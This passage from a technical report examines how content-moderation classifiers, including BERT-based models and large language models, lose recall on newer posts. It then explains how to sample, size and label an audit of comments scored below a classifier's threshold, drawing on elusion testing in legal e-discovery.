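Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They sorted abusive and harmless posts separately by date, then trained on the earliest 70% of each and tested on the latest 15% of each, so violations made up the same share of the test set as in a random split. They used five datasets in four languages, with BERT or a closely related model. Their published results for each class include recall on abuse, and m can be calculated as 100% minus the precision for the harmless class.

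| Dataset | Time span | Macro-F1, random → chronological | Recall on abuse | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6 → 74.7 | 84% → 40% | 7.4% → 22.4% |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 → 65.1 | 50% → 31% | 8.6% → 11.8% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 → 72.7 | 55% → 42% | 15.0% → 17.2% |
| English, abuse | 10 days | 92.1 → 91.4 | 84% → 77% | 2.4% → 3.2% |
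| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 → 76.8 | 64% → 75% | 16.8% → 13.8% |

Recall fell in four of the five. In the Spanish data, the share of hateful tweets the classifier missed rose from 45% to 58%, but macro-F1 hardly moved. The classifier was flagging fewer tweets, and a larger share of those it flagged were hateful, so precision rose from 66% to 84% and nearly offset the fall in recall. In the Italian monthly samples, by contrast, F1 made the problem look worse than it was.

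Some of these changes are uncertain. The published rates imply that only about 77 of the 506 tweets in the Italian test set were hateful, so each percentage point of recall represents less than one tweet. Elapsed time is also not a good predictor of the loss, since the dataset covering eight years shows an improvement.

How the researchers collected the data seems to matter more. The English sexism and racism dataset, which had the largest fall, came partly from searches for particular terms, including the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking competition. Tweets about the show dominate the abusive part of the later test set but hardly appear in the training data. Jin and colleagues found that the classifier often missed attacks that named contestants but did better when a tweet also contained gendered words. The collectors of the Chinese dataset searched for general terms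 such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", which don't depend on a particular event.

Removing words tied to specific topics reduced the loss of macro-F1 on the English data from 12.9 points to 9.7, though it also lowered the scores themselves. Jin and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a general language model, which they prompted without training it on the tweets. It scored 71.5 on the later tweets and 64.3 on the random sample. The later tweets contained more swearing, which may have made them easier to classify. The trained classifier therefore did worse on later tweets because its training data included no abuse aimed at the same people, not because the later abuse was harder in itself.

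A fall in recall from 84% to 40% is therefore best read as an example of what can happen when one unfamiliar topic suddenly accounts for most of the violations. On a large platform with thousands of topics, one television show would affect overall recall much less, though it could still sharply reduce recall in the community that discusses it.

### Other tasks, and some null results

Hate speech detection may be more sensitive to time than other kinds of text classification. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, compared five tasks on Twitter using ten pre-trained models. They trained each model either on earlier tweets only or on a mixture that included tweets from the test period, and kept the amount of training data the same. The models with only earlier tweets lost, on average:

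| Task | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 2.4 |
| Deciding which meaning of a name applies | 1.7 |
| Sorting tweets by topic | 0.8 |
| Telling positive from negative sentiment | −0.1 |

They argue that performance suffers where a task depends on names and events. A reader can usually tell that a tweet is happy without knowing who it mentions, but may need to know who someone is to recognise an insult.

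That fits what Jin and colleagues saw, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems because both teams used the same collection of English tweets for hate speech. Ushio and Camacho-Collados's test tweets all date from 4 to 14 March 2015, and their examples include tweets about the same cooking show. Part of the loss also came from the labels, because the training sets with only earlier tweets contained a smaller share of hateful ones. When the researchers equalised the shares, the average advantage of same-period training shrank from 5.2% to 3.1%, and two of the ten models did slightly better when trained only on earlier tweets.

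*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) reports a clearer null result. Pre-trained models did not get worse on some tasks, especially those where the correct answer doesn't depend on the date, though retraining on recent data still gave the best results. Models without pre-training got worse much more consistently. The Reddit classifiers had no pre-training, so they are of the kind more prone to getting worse.

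### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing classifiers like these. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective API, a Google toxicity classifier that many platforms used, as part of a wider move to generative language models. Such a model takes the platform's policy as ordinary text and applies it to each comment. It is trained on a wide range of writing and doesn't depend on one year's removals, so results from 2020 or 2023 may not apply to it.

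*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of newer models on dated posts, with 20 language models and moderation tools labelling English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset covering 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the six years while F1 on harmless posts rose. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 76.2 to 60.3 on hateful posts. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations of words and fail to recognise newer ones.

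But the make-up of the sample changed here as well. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled anything hateful, so its score on harmless posts depends only on how common those posts were. Working backwards from that score, about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. With those shares, each model's approximate recall follows from its two F1 scores:

| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Implied recall, 2017 → 2022 |
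|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 → 60 | 81% → 81% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68 → 53 | 87% → 93% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 75 → 56 | 74% → 66% |
| mT0-large | 50 → 38 | 49% → 49% |
| Perspective API | 49 → 44 | 35% → 34% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues give mT0-large as their example of decline, but its recall appears not to have changed. Of these five models, only FLAN-T5-xl seems to have missed a larger share of violations in 2022 than in 2017. That difference could be chance, because the published scores suggest that the 2017 sample had little more than a hundred posts.

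A more basic problem with reading these results as ageing is that GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, which is later than every post in the test. A difference between 2017 and 2022 can show that some years are harder to classify than others, but not how the model will do on posts written after its training data ends.

Their second experiment tested the effect of new words directly, by replacing one word in each of 341 Reddit sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", chosen to keep the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their classification of more than 10% of the sentences. The figure was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective API. A changed classification could be a new miss, a new false alarm or the correction of an earlier mistake, so these figures measure sensitivity to unfamiliar words, not loss of recall.

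*PersonaHate* (2026) reports results for commercial models on six topics that arose after the older hate speech datasets, including masks, vaccines, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose F1 averaged 80.8 on four established datasets, caught only 5% of the hateful posts about vaccines, 3% of those about masks and 1% of those about the Capitol. It gave a valid answer for nearly every post, so refusals don't explain the result. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 of the commercial models, 69.8, but its best and worst topics were 46.5 points apart.

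The definition of hate is a more likely cause of the low recall than gaps in the model's knowledge of recent events. Such gaps are unlikely because a 2025 model's training data will include a lot of text about masks and the Capitol attack. Many policies define hate as attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion, and this may exclude hostility toward people who wear masks. If this is the reason, the low recall is closer to the effect of a wider rule than of changing language. In either case, an operator would see a model with good benchmark scores that misses nearly all of a new category.

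Older posts can be harder to classify than newer ones. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested leading Persian hate speech models on 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022. The models reached an F1 of 79 and had the most trouble with tweets from the earlier years.

### Gradual and sudden losses

How long a past check remains useful depends partly on whether losses build up slowly or arrive at once. According to Justen and colleagues, most studies of text classification find that losses build up steadily. In the longest study they cite, which covers 1948 to 2016, classifiers that sorted sentences from American party platforms by party lost up to 40 points of F1 when the training and test years were far apart. But they also cite a classifier of opinions about vaccines whose performance fell by about 20% in the first months of 2020, and their own results show a similar break in March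 of that year.

In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the ROC-AUC of a classifier that predicted engagement with Stack Exchange questions fell steadily but quickly, from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. What draws attention on a forum probably changes faster than what counts as an insult, so this result is closer to a worst case for moderation than to a forecast.

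The most systematic evidence comes from outside moderation. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets covering subjects such as medicine, law, patents and news. It used each model's score on one period to predict its score on a later one. The prediction error grew smoothly with each month between the two periods, and the frequency of very large errors grew fastest. Predicting next year's score from the latest year alone gave errors about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all past years.

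Thomas and colleagues also found that scores can rise or fall on later data. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers. When they trained small language models on web text from single years, the models' performance fell more on later text than on earlier text, the same asymmetry as in the German comments. An old test result is therefore less reliable than a recent one, but its age alone doesn't show whether it is now too high or too low.

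### What researchers have measured below the threshold

None of these studies repeats the Reddit check on low-scoring comments from a platform's ordinary traffic. The closest published equivalents are the values of m from Jin and colleagues and from the Italian monthly samples. Those values run from 2% to 22% and can't be compared with Reddit's 1%, because researchers had used keyword searches to raise the share of violations in the datasets.

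Bokaei and colleagues came closest in design. For each of ten years, they took 500 Persian tweets at random and another 50 from each tenth of a classifier's score range, and three people labelled every tweet. That gives at least 250 labelled tweets a year with scores below 0.5. They were building a benchmark and used the scores only to choose tweets, but they have released the data. With the scores, anyone could check whether tweets in the same score band were equally likely to be hateful in 2013 and in 2022. Wu and Resnick also used scores to choose comments for labelling, but their aim was to estimate the prevalence of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube over time.

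Anyone making such a comparison with a hosted classifier has to keep the classifier constant. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that Perspective API's scores varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models researchers were using it to assess. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to updates to the classifier.

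It is also unclear how far the published losses apply to a classifier with a deliberately low threshold. Most of the moderation studies count a comment as flagged when the model scores "violation" as the more likely label. The Reddit pipeline flags comments more readily. If a violation would have scored well above a low threshold, changing language can reduce its score and it will still be flagged. GPT-3.5-turbo's results on the 2022 posts in *Hatevolution* give this some support, since it labelled about three quarters of them as hateful and its recall did not fall.

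A low threshold offers less protection when a violation contains nothing the classifier recognises, as in the attacks on cooking contestants by name. The score of such a comment may drop from high to very low. Each published loss was measured at a single threshold, so the protection from a low threshold is plausible but untested.

The falls in recall that Jin and colleagues found can still give a sense of scale for Reddit. Take the r/videos classifiers, with a recall of 87% in the base period, and assume the 2020 prevalence of 4.28% and an unchanged false-positive rate. Different losses of recall would then lead to these results in a sample of 400 comments below the threshold:

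| Fall in recall | Where a fall of this size occurred | m | Expected violations in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.7% | 3 |
| 13 points | Spanish, 10 months | 1.5% | 6 |
| 19 points | Italian, 26 months | 1.8% | 7 |
| 44 points | English, 33 months | 3.1% | 13 |

Park and colleagues found five. If recall had fallen by 44 points, they would have found five or fewer only about one time in 70, so under these assumptions their check is good evidence against a collapse that large. If recall had fallen by 19 points, they would have found that few more than a quarter of the time, so a loss like the Spanish or Italian one could have happened on Reddit between 2017 and 2020 without showing up in the sample.

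## Drawing the low-score sample and choosing its size

Park and colleagues' 400 labels could have missed a substantial loss of recall, and labelling more flagged comments would not have helped. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that labels on the items a system selects put no useful limit on what it leaves out. Suppose two platforms have the same flagged comments with the same labels, but every comment below the threshold is harmless on one platform and a violation on the other. An auditor who reads only flagged comments has the same evidence in both cases, so they cannot tell the platforms apart.

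The labels therefore have to come from below the threshold. An auditor can draw the sample in five steps:

1. Decide on the later period, the kinds of comment that are eligible, the threshold, the sample size and the result that will count as a pass.
2. List every eligible comment from that period. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame.
3. Score the whole list with the same classifier that passed the base-period check.
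4. Count the comments above and below the threshold, which gives the flagged share, and set the flagged ones aside.
5. Draw comments at random from the rest, without replacement.

The decisions in step 1 have to come before anyone sees a label. If an auditor reads the missed violations, lowers the threshold just enough to catch them, and then uses the same sample to report m for the new threshold, the result will look better than it should, because the auditor chose the threshold to fit those comments. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow any amount of such tuning, but only if the auditor then tests the outcome on fresh labels. An auditor can also name several candidate thresholds in advance and test them all, but this takes more labels. If no violations turn up, 299 labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that m is below 1% at one threshold. For ten thresholds with a separate sample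 each, the same overall confidence takes 528 labels per threshold.

Step 3 is harder when another company hosts the classifier. Wu and Resnick found that Perspective API began returning much lower scores for many comments in May 2022, so it was in effect a different classifier from then on. An auditor can detect such a change by keeping a few thousand old comments with their original scores and scoring them again on the day of the draw.

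For step 5, it helps if someone else can repeat the draw. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a review of research on language-model benchmarks, checked a sample of the papers that its automated screening had discarded. It sorted the papers by identifier and drew from the list with a fixed random seed, so anyone with the same list and seed would get the same sample.

### Which comments, and from which weeks

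The auditor has to decide whether to list comments that moderators removed. The auditor should leave them out if the purpose is to learn what readers still see. Park and colleagues left them out, and so did Wu and Resnick for Reddit. Measuring how well the classifier works on everything people post requires including them, so someone has to record comments before moderators remove them. On Reddit the choice probably matters little, since moderators removed only about a tenth of violations in 2020. On a platform that removes most violations, the two lists could give very different values of m.

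Whichever list the auditor chooses, moderators should have had the same amount of time to remove violations in both periods. If the older comments are collected from an archive years after posting and the newer ones the morning after, the newer pool will still contain violations that moderators would remove by evening. The newer period would then look worse even if nothing had changed.

An increase in comments that could never be violations, such as automated messages, can lower m even if the classifier treats people's comments exactly as before. If automated messages grew from none of the below-threshold pool to a third of it, m would fall from 1% to 0.67%. Auditors should exclude such messages by the same rule in both periods.

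The length of the window matters too. Park and colleagues' later window covered only three weeks, which included the holidays and came shortly after a presidential election, so it may not be typical of the year. With the German newspaper comments, an auditor who sampled only January 2020 would have missed the much larger loss in March.

Spreading the draw over several months makes the result less sensitive to a few unusual weeks, and it requires no extra labels if the auditor only wants an average. Separate results for each quarter require more labels, because a sample of 400 spread over a year has only about 100 comments per quarter. Even if none of those 100 is a violation, the rate for that quarter could still be as high as 3%.

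Comments are easier to collect and understand when everything in a few dozen threads is labeled, but violations cluster in quarrels, so ten comments from one thread provide less information than ten from different threads. With ten comments per thread and a correlation of only 0.05 between comments in the same thread, 400 labels provide about as much information as 276 independent ones.

### Communities of unequal size

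Sampling each community in proportion to its volume estimates m for the average comment, which is the value the prevalence formula needs. A simple random draw from one pooled list of below-threshold comments does this automatically. Drawing equal numbers from every community would instead estimate m for the average community.

The difference can be large. Park and colleagues estimated that violations made up 4.9% of comments in the average subreddit in 2016–2017, but 6.25% of comments overall, because larger communities tended to have higher violation rates. Estimates for individual subreddits ranged from 0.9% in r/AskHistorians to 14.5% in r/politics. If m varies similarly, the two designs will give different answers. For 2020, the researchers had scored up to 2,000 comments from each subreddit. If they drew their 400 from that collection without weighting, small communities counted about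 as much as large ones.

A sample with equal shares from each subreddit can be reweighted to represent the average comment, but a few labels from the largest subreddits then carry most of the weight. If ten of the 97 subreddits had half the comments, the 400 reweighted labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 150 labels drawn at random from all comments.

Neither design can reliably estimate the violation rate in a single subreddit. Splitting 400 comments equally among the 97 subreddits gives each about four, and if none of the four is a violation, the true rate could still be above 50%. To show that m is below 2% in every subreddit, an auditor would have to label at least 149 comments in each, or about 14,500 in all, and find no violations.

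Park and colleagues' estimate of 0.9% for r/AskHistorians apparently comes entirely from m, the assumed violation rate below the threshold. They set m at about 1% for every subreddit, so their estimate for a community can be below 1% only if its flagged comments are violations even less often than that. They labelled 32 flagged comments per subreddit, and a single violation would have put precision at 3%, so apparently none of the 32 was a violation. Nobody had measured the rate below the threshold closely for r/AskHistorians, if at all.

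### Intervals for a handful of violations

The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n]

where n is the number of labels. It works badly for rare events. If a sample contains no violations, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the auditor had proved that none exist.

An exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For four violations in 400 comments, its upper limit is 2.5%, because at that true rate a sample of 400 would contain four or fewer violations only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is 0.3%, the rate at which a sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that "exact" means at least 95% of intervals from repeated samples will contain the true rate,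 whatever it is. Because of this guarantee, exact intervals are often somewhat wider than they need to be.

The Wilson interval is a good approximation that is easier to calculate. It contains every possible value of m that satisfies

|observed rate − m| ≤ 1.96 × √[m(1 − m) / n]

Unlike the textbook formula, this one bases the margin on the possible true rate instead of the observed rate, so the interval does not shrink to zero width when the count is zero.

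| Result | Exact | Wilson | Textbook formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 400 (Reddit, 2016–2017) | 0.3–2.5% | 0.4–2.5% | 0.0–2.0% |
| 5 of 400 (Reddit, 2020) | 0.4–2.9% | 0.5–2.9% | 0.2–2.3% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.5–1.8% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.4–1.6% |
| 0 of 400 | 0–0.9% | 0–1.0% | 0–0% |

The row for 10 of 1,000 covers the other possible size of the base-period sample.

These ranges are wide in practical terms. The base-period sample is compatible with both an m of 0.3% and an m of 2.5%. With the flagged share and precision of the r/videos example, the classifiers miss about 4% of violations at the lower value and 27% at the higher one.

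The size of the pool hardly affects the interval. A random sample of 400 is about as informative about ten million comments as about ten thousand. Switching to the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing without replacement, is worthwhile only when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the pool, as it might be in a small forum.

When a sample of n comments contains no violations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is m, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is close to 3/n. In the check of discarded papers, the author read 200 of 980,323 and found none that should have been kept. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% could still be eligible, which is more than 14,000 papers, so *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* rightly describes the result as "not proof of negligible omissions".

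(The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of error at the top. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n. That is why 0 of 400 gives 0.9% in the table and not 0.75%.)

The rule is a poor guide to planning unless violations below the threshold are very rare. An auditor who labels a sample of 299 to show that m is below 1% needs every label to be clean. That will happen about three times in four if the true rate is 0.1%, but less than a quarter of the time if it is 0.5%.

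### What the Reddit comparison can rule out

The observed rate rose by 0.25 percentage points between the two Reddit samples. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −1.2 to +1.7 points using the normal approximation, and from about −1.5 to +2.0 when built from the two Wilson intervals. Park and colleagues wrote that their result replicated, but the data rule out only a very large change, and the below-threshold violation rate could have more than doubled.

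A significance test would have been equally insensitive. With four violations in the first sample, the second would have needed 13, more than three times as many, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard exact test.

To plan a better comparison, an auditor chooses the smallest change worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, which statisticians call the power of the test. For two samples of equal size, an approximate formula is

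n per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₂ − m₁)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the true rates in the two periods, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 to 80% power.

| Rise in m | Labels needed per period |
|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 770 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.25% | 28,000 |

With 400 labels per period, the chance of detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% is at most about one in five. Labelling more comments from 2020 would help only a little, because the base-period rate is so uncertain. Even if every below-threshold comment from 2020 were labelled and the rate were exactly 2%, an exact test against a base-period sample of 400 would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time. An operator who expects to check a classifier in later years should therefore label a large sample at the start, while the base-period comments are easy to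 collect.

Using a test for difference is also a problem in itself, because the test assumes that nothing has changed unless there is strong evidence otherwise. A small sample rarely provides that evidence, so the fewer items an auditor reviews, the more likely the classifier is to pass.

A non-inferiority test reverses this. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The auditor sets a margin in advance, assumes that m has risen by at least that much, and passes the classifier only if the upper confidence limit for the change is below the margin. A small sample gives a wide interval, so the classifier fails.

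A non-inferiority test needs about 1,200 labels per period for 80% power, assuming a margin of 1 point, a true rate of 1% in both periods and a one-sided 5% test. That is fewer than the 2,300 needed to detect a doubling, partly because the test is one-sided. The Reddit samples would not have passed, because the one-sided upper limit for the change is about 1.5 points. They could have passed only if the researchers had accepted an m of 2.5%.

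The margin should be based on how much harm the operator will tolerate. Suppose the operator of r/videos could accept a rise in the miss rate from 13% to 20%. If the flagged share and precision stayed the same, m would rise by about 0.7 points, and ruling out a rise that large would take about 2,500 labels per period. If prevalence has fallen, as it apparently had on Reddit by 2020, the margin should be added to the m expected from an equally good classifier at the new prevalence (about 0.7% in that case), not to the old 1%.

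Operators who only want to know whether m is now below a fixed ceiling don't need to compare it with the earlier period. If the true rate is 1%, about 1,000 labels from the later period give an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is below 2%. With 400 labels, showing this would require finding no more than three violations, which has only a 43% chance of happening, and Park and colleagues found five.

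### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

In a simple random sample, most of the labeled comments have very low scores, where violations are probably rarest. The auditor can make better use of the labels by dividing the pool into score bands, called strata, and sampling each one separately.

Park and colleagues do not report how the violations they found were spread between scores of 0 and 79, but they were probably more common near the threshold. Suppose that the 10% of the pool nearest the threshold has a violation rate of 6.4% and the other 90% has a rate of 0.4%. The overall rate is

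m = 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 6.4% = 1%

The best division of a fixed number of labels is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each band a share proportional to

size of band × √[rate × (1 − rate)]

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes/no label, so a band gets more labels if it is large or if its labels are hard to predict. In this example, the products are 0.9 × 0.063 = 0.057 for the far band and 0.1 × 0.245 = 0.024 for the near one, so out of 400 labels, 280 go to the far band and 120 to the near one.

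This sample would contain about nine violations on average, compared with four in a simple random sample. Nine in 400 is 2.2%, which is not an estimate of m, because the near band is over-represented. The auditor has to calculate the rate in each band and weight it by the band's share of the pool:

estimated m = 0.9 × (violations in far band / 280) + 0.1 × (violations in near band / 120)

The standard error of this estimate is 0.41 points, against 0.50 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 600 labels to match it. Nearly all the gain comes from sampling the two bands at different rates. If the auditor drew from the same two bands in proportion to their size, taking 360 and 40 labels, the sample would be only as precise as a simple random sample of about 414.

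Wu and Resnick used a design loosely based on Neyman allocation, with about 1,150 labelled comments from each of three platforms. They recommend using a classifier's scores to choose the sample whenever one class is much rarer than the other.

The auditor has to choose the division before knowing the rates. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights are the bands' actual shares of the pool, which the auditor knows from the scores. The table shows how many labels from a simple random sample would give the same precision as a sample of 400 under each of two divisions. The overall rate is 1% in every row.

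| True rate in far band | True rate in near band | 280 far, 120 near | 100 far, 300 near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6.4% | 600 | 290 |
| 1% | 1% | 340 | 120 |
| 1.1% | 0.1% | 310 | 110 |

The moderate division gains a lot if the guess is right and loses less than a quarter of its value if the guess is badly wrong. Putting most of the labels near the threshold does worse than simple random sampling in every row, even when violations are concentrated there, because the far band is so large that a small error in its rate matters more than one near the threshold.

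Drift makes this a serious risk, because the natural source for the rates in each band is the base period, and new kinds of violation may not follow the old pattern. If the classifier has started to miss a new form of abuse because it does not recognise the words, much of that abuse may be in the far band, where we would expect few violations based on the old data.

The far band also limits how far an interval for the whole estimate can shrink. In the example, its 280 labels would contain about one violation on average and quite often none. With none, the rule of three still allows a rate of 1.1% across 90% of the pool, so an interval that treats the far band as free of violations would be much too narrow. (A later section covers intervals for weighted samples.)

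### Lessons from the elusion test

Lawyers call m the elusion rate and have been testing it for years. Content moderators can expect most of the problems that lawyers have run into.

Lawyers commonly wanted a "margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence", for which online calculators gave a sample size of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" and a rule for ending a review that is named after that number. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, and the 2% means two percentage points, which is too wide a margin to be useful when the rate is near 1%.

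*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) illustrates the mistake of reading "plus or minus 2%" as 2% of the estimate. Its example is a survey in which 48 of 2,400 Canadians, or 2%, believe that the earth is flat. A margin of two percentage points would be as large as the estimate itself. The actual interval is narrower, from 1.48% to 2.65%, but still much less precise than "plus or minus 2%" suggests to most readers. Estimating the number of flat-earthers to within 2% of that number would take a sample of about 518,000.

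Grossman and Cormack (2021) later apply the same criticism, in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, to samples of 385, the size that calculators give for a margin of error of five points. They conclude that samples of 385 or even 2,400 can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. Park and colleagues' samples of 400 are close to 385, so this conclusion applies to them too.

The uncertainty grows when lawyers convert elusion into recall. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues work through a case with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the 491,500 excluded documents and find 10 relevant ones. Elusion is 0.67%, with an interval from 0.35% to 1.2%. Recall is then 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even the recall interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 relevant documents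 as known, when that number also comes from a sample. Several of the writers work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Lawyers sometimes agree in advance to accept elusion below a benchmark such as 2%. Grossman and Cormack object that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information", for the same reason that m alone does not give the miss rate.

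A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows what can happen when the pool is badly defined. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 excluded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which turned up 28 documents, all relevant. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), the court's special master, Favro, required Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

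The absence of the 28 documents from the sample is weak evidence against the elusion test, although Favro thought it cast doubt on the test. The sample was only 0.4% of the pool, and a random draw of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. Two relevant documents in 2,397 already implied that about 490 remained, with an exact interval from about 60 to 1,780. The disputed searches had just produced 54. The low percentage had made a large number of misses easy to overlook, but the sample was enough to estimate them without new search terms.

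Favro's other objection was sounder. Deal Genius had collected two employees' entire mailboxes, although the court had asked for only about four years of email, so the pool may have contained hundreds of thousands of messages outside the scope of the case. Those messages would have lowered the elusion rate, and reviewers would have wasted effort labeling any that were sampled.

The case also shows that a targeted search can find violations that a random sample will miss. A moderator who suspects that people are using a new slur should search for it among items scoring below the threshold. The results can't be added to the random sample when estimating m, because they weren't drawn at random, but they may show what kind of violation the classifier is missing.

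Grossman and Cormack recommend keeping the customary total of 2,400 labels but dividing it differently. They would take 400 from the documents selected for production, 400 from those that human reviewers rejected, and 1,600 from those that the software excluded. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, the upper limit for elusion is 0.23%. For a pipeline like the one on Reddit, the three groups would be flagged comments that people confirmed as violations, flagged comments that people cleared, and comments below the threshold. An expert would then label all 2,400 in random order, without knowing which group each came from.

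## Labelling comments that are almost all harmless

All of these sample sizes assume that the labels are correct. But labellers make mistakes, and a low-score sample gives them far more chances to mark a harmless comment as a violation than to miss a violation. In a sample of 400 comments with an m of 1%, four are violations and 396 are harmless.

### How a few wrong labels distort a low rate

Two rates describe a labeller's mistakes. The labeller's recall, r, is the fraction of real violations that the labeller marks as violations. The labeller's false-positive rate, f, is the fraction of harmless comments that the labeller marks as violations. Then

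observed rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate m is 1% and the labeller has an r of 80% and an f of 0.5%, the observed rate is 0.8% + 0.495%, or about 1.3%. More than a third of the comments marked as violations are harmless. If a more careful labeller had found 1% in the base period, the auditor would see a slightly larger rise than the one on Reddit, even though the true rate had not changed.

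When violations are this rare, the observed rate depends much more on f than on r. If r falls from 80% to 70%, the observed rate drops by only 0.1 percentage points, but if f rises from 0.5% to 0.75%, which is one more mistake in every 400 comments, the observed rate rises by 0.25 points.

On flagged comments, the same labeller understates the violation rate. If 20% of them are violations, it will report 16.4%. Together, the two errors would make the miss rate in the r/videos example look like 19% instead of 13%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this problem. They show that the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is f / (1 − r + f), which is 2.4% for this labeller. The labels overstate lower rates and understate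 higher ones.

Label errors also make real changes look smaller. If r and f stay the same, the observed change is the true change multiplied by (r − f), here 0.795. If m doubled from 1% to 2%, the observed rate would rise from 1.3% to 2.1%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 4,100 labels per period, compared with 2,300 if the labels had no errors.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

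An auditor who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (1.295% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) gives back the true 1%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate r and f by giving the labeller comments with known answers, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected m:

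| Estimate | Standard error it adds to m |
|---|---|
| r, from 100 known violations | 0.05 points |
| f, from 100 known harmless comments | 0.88 points |
| f, from 400 known harmless comments | 0.44 points |
| f, from 2,000 known harmless comments | 0.20 points |
| f, from 10,000 known harmless comments | 0.09 points |

A hundred known violations are enough to estimate r, because r applies to only 1% of the sample. Even a small error in f matters, because f applies to the other 99%. For comparison, sampling error with 400 comments adds about 0.71 points.

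The correction could completely change the Reddit result. If the reader of the base-period sample had an f of 1%, all four violations found in the 400 comments could be mistakes, and the corrected m would be zero. To show with 95% confidence that f was below 0.2%, the reader would have had to label about 1,500 known harmless comments without error.

The known comments also have to resemble the sample. A gold set full of borderline cases will overstate f, because labellers rarely mislabel plainly harmless comments. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation items from the same random sample they use for the measurement. They normally publish uncorrected figures, and apply the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. With a measured rate of 1%, that limit is 0.1%, and a labeller would have to label about 3,000 known harmless comments without a mistake to confirm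 that they stay below it.

### How rarity changes people's judgement

The correction treats r and f as fixed properties of a labeller. Psychologists have found that both can change with the share of targets people see, but have found changes in opposite directions.

Older research found that people miss things more often when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects just as well when targets were rare, but they required more evidence before reporting one, which lowers r and usually f. The average shift in how much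 evidence they required was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the true average is probably lower. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

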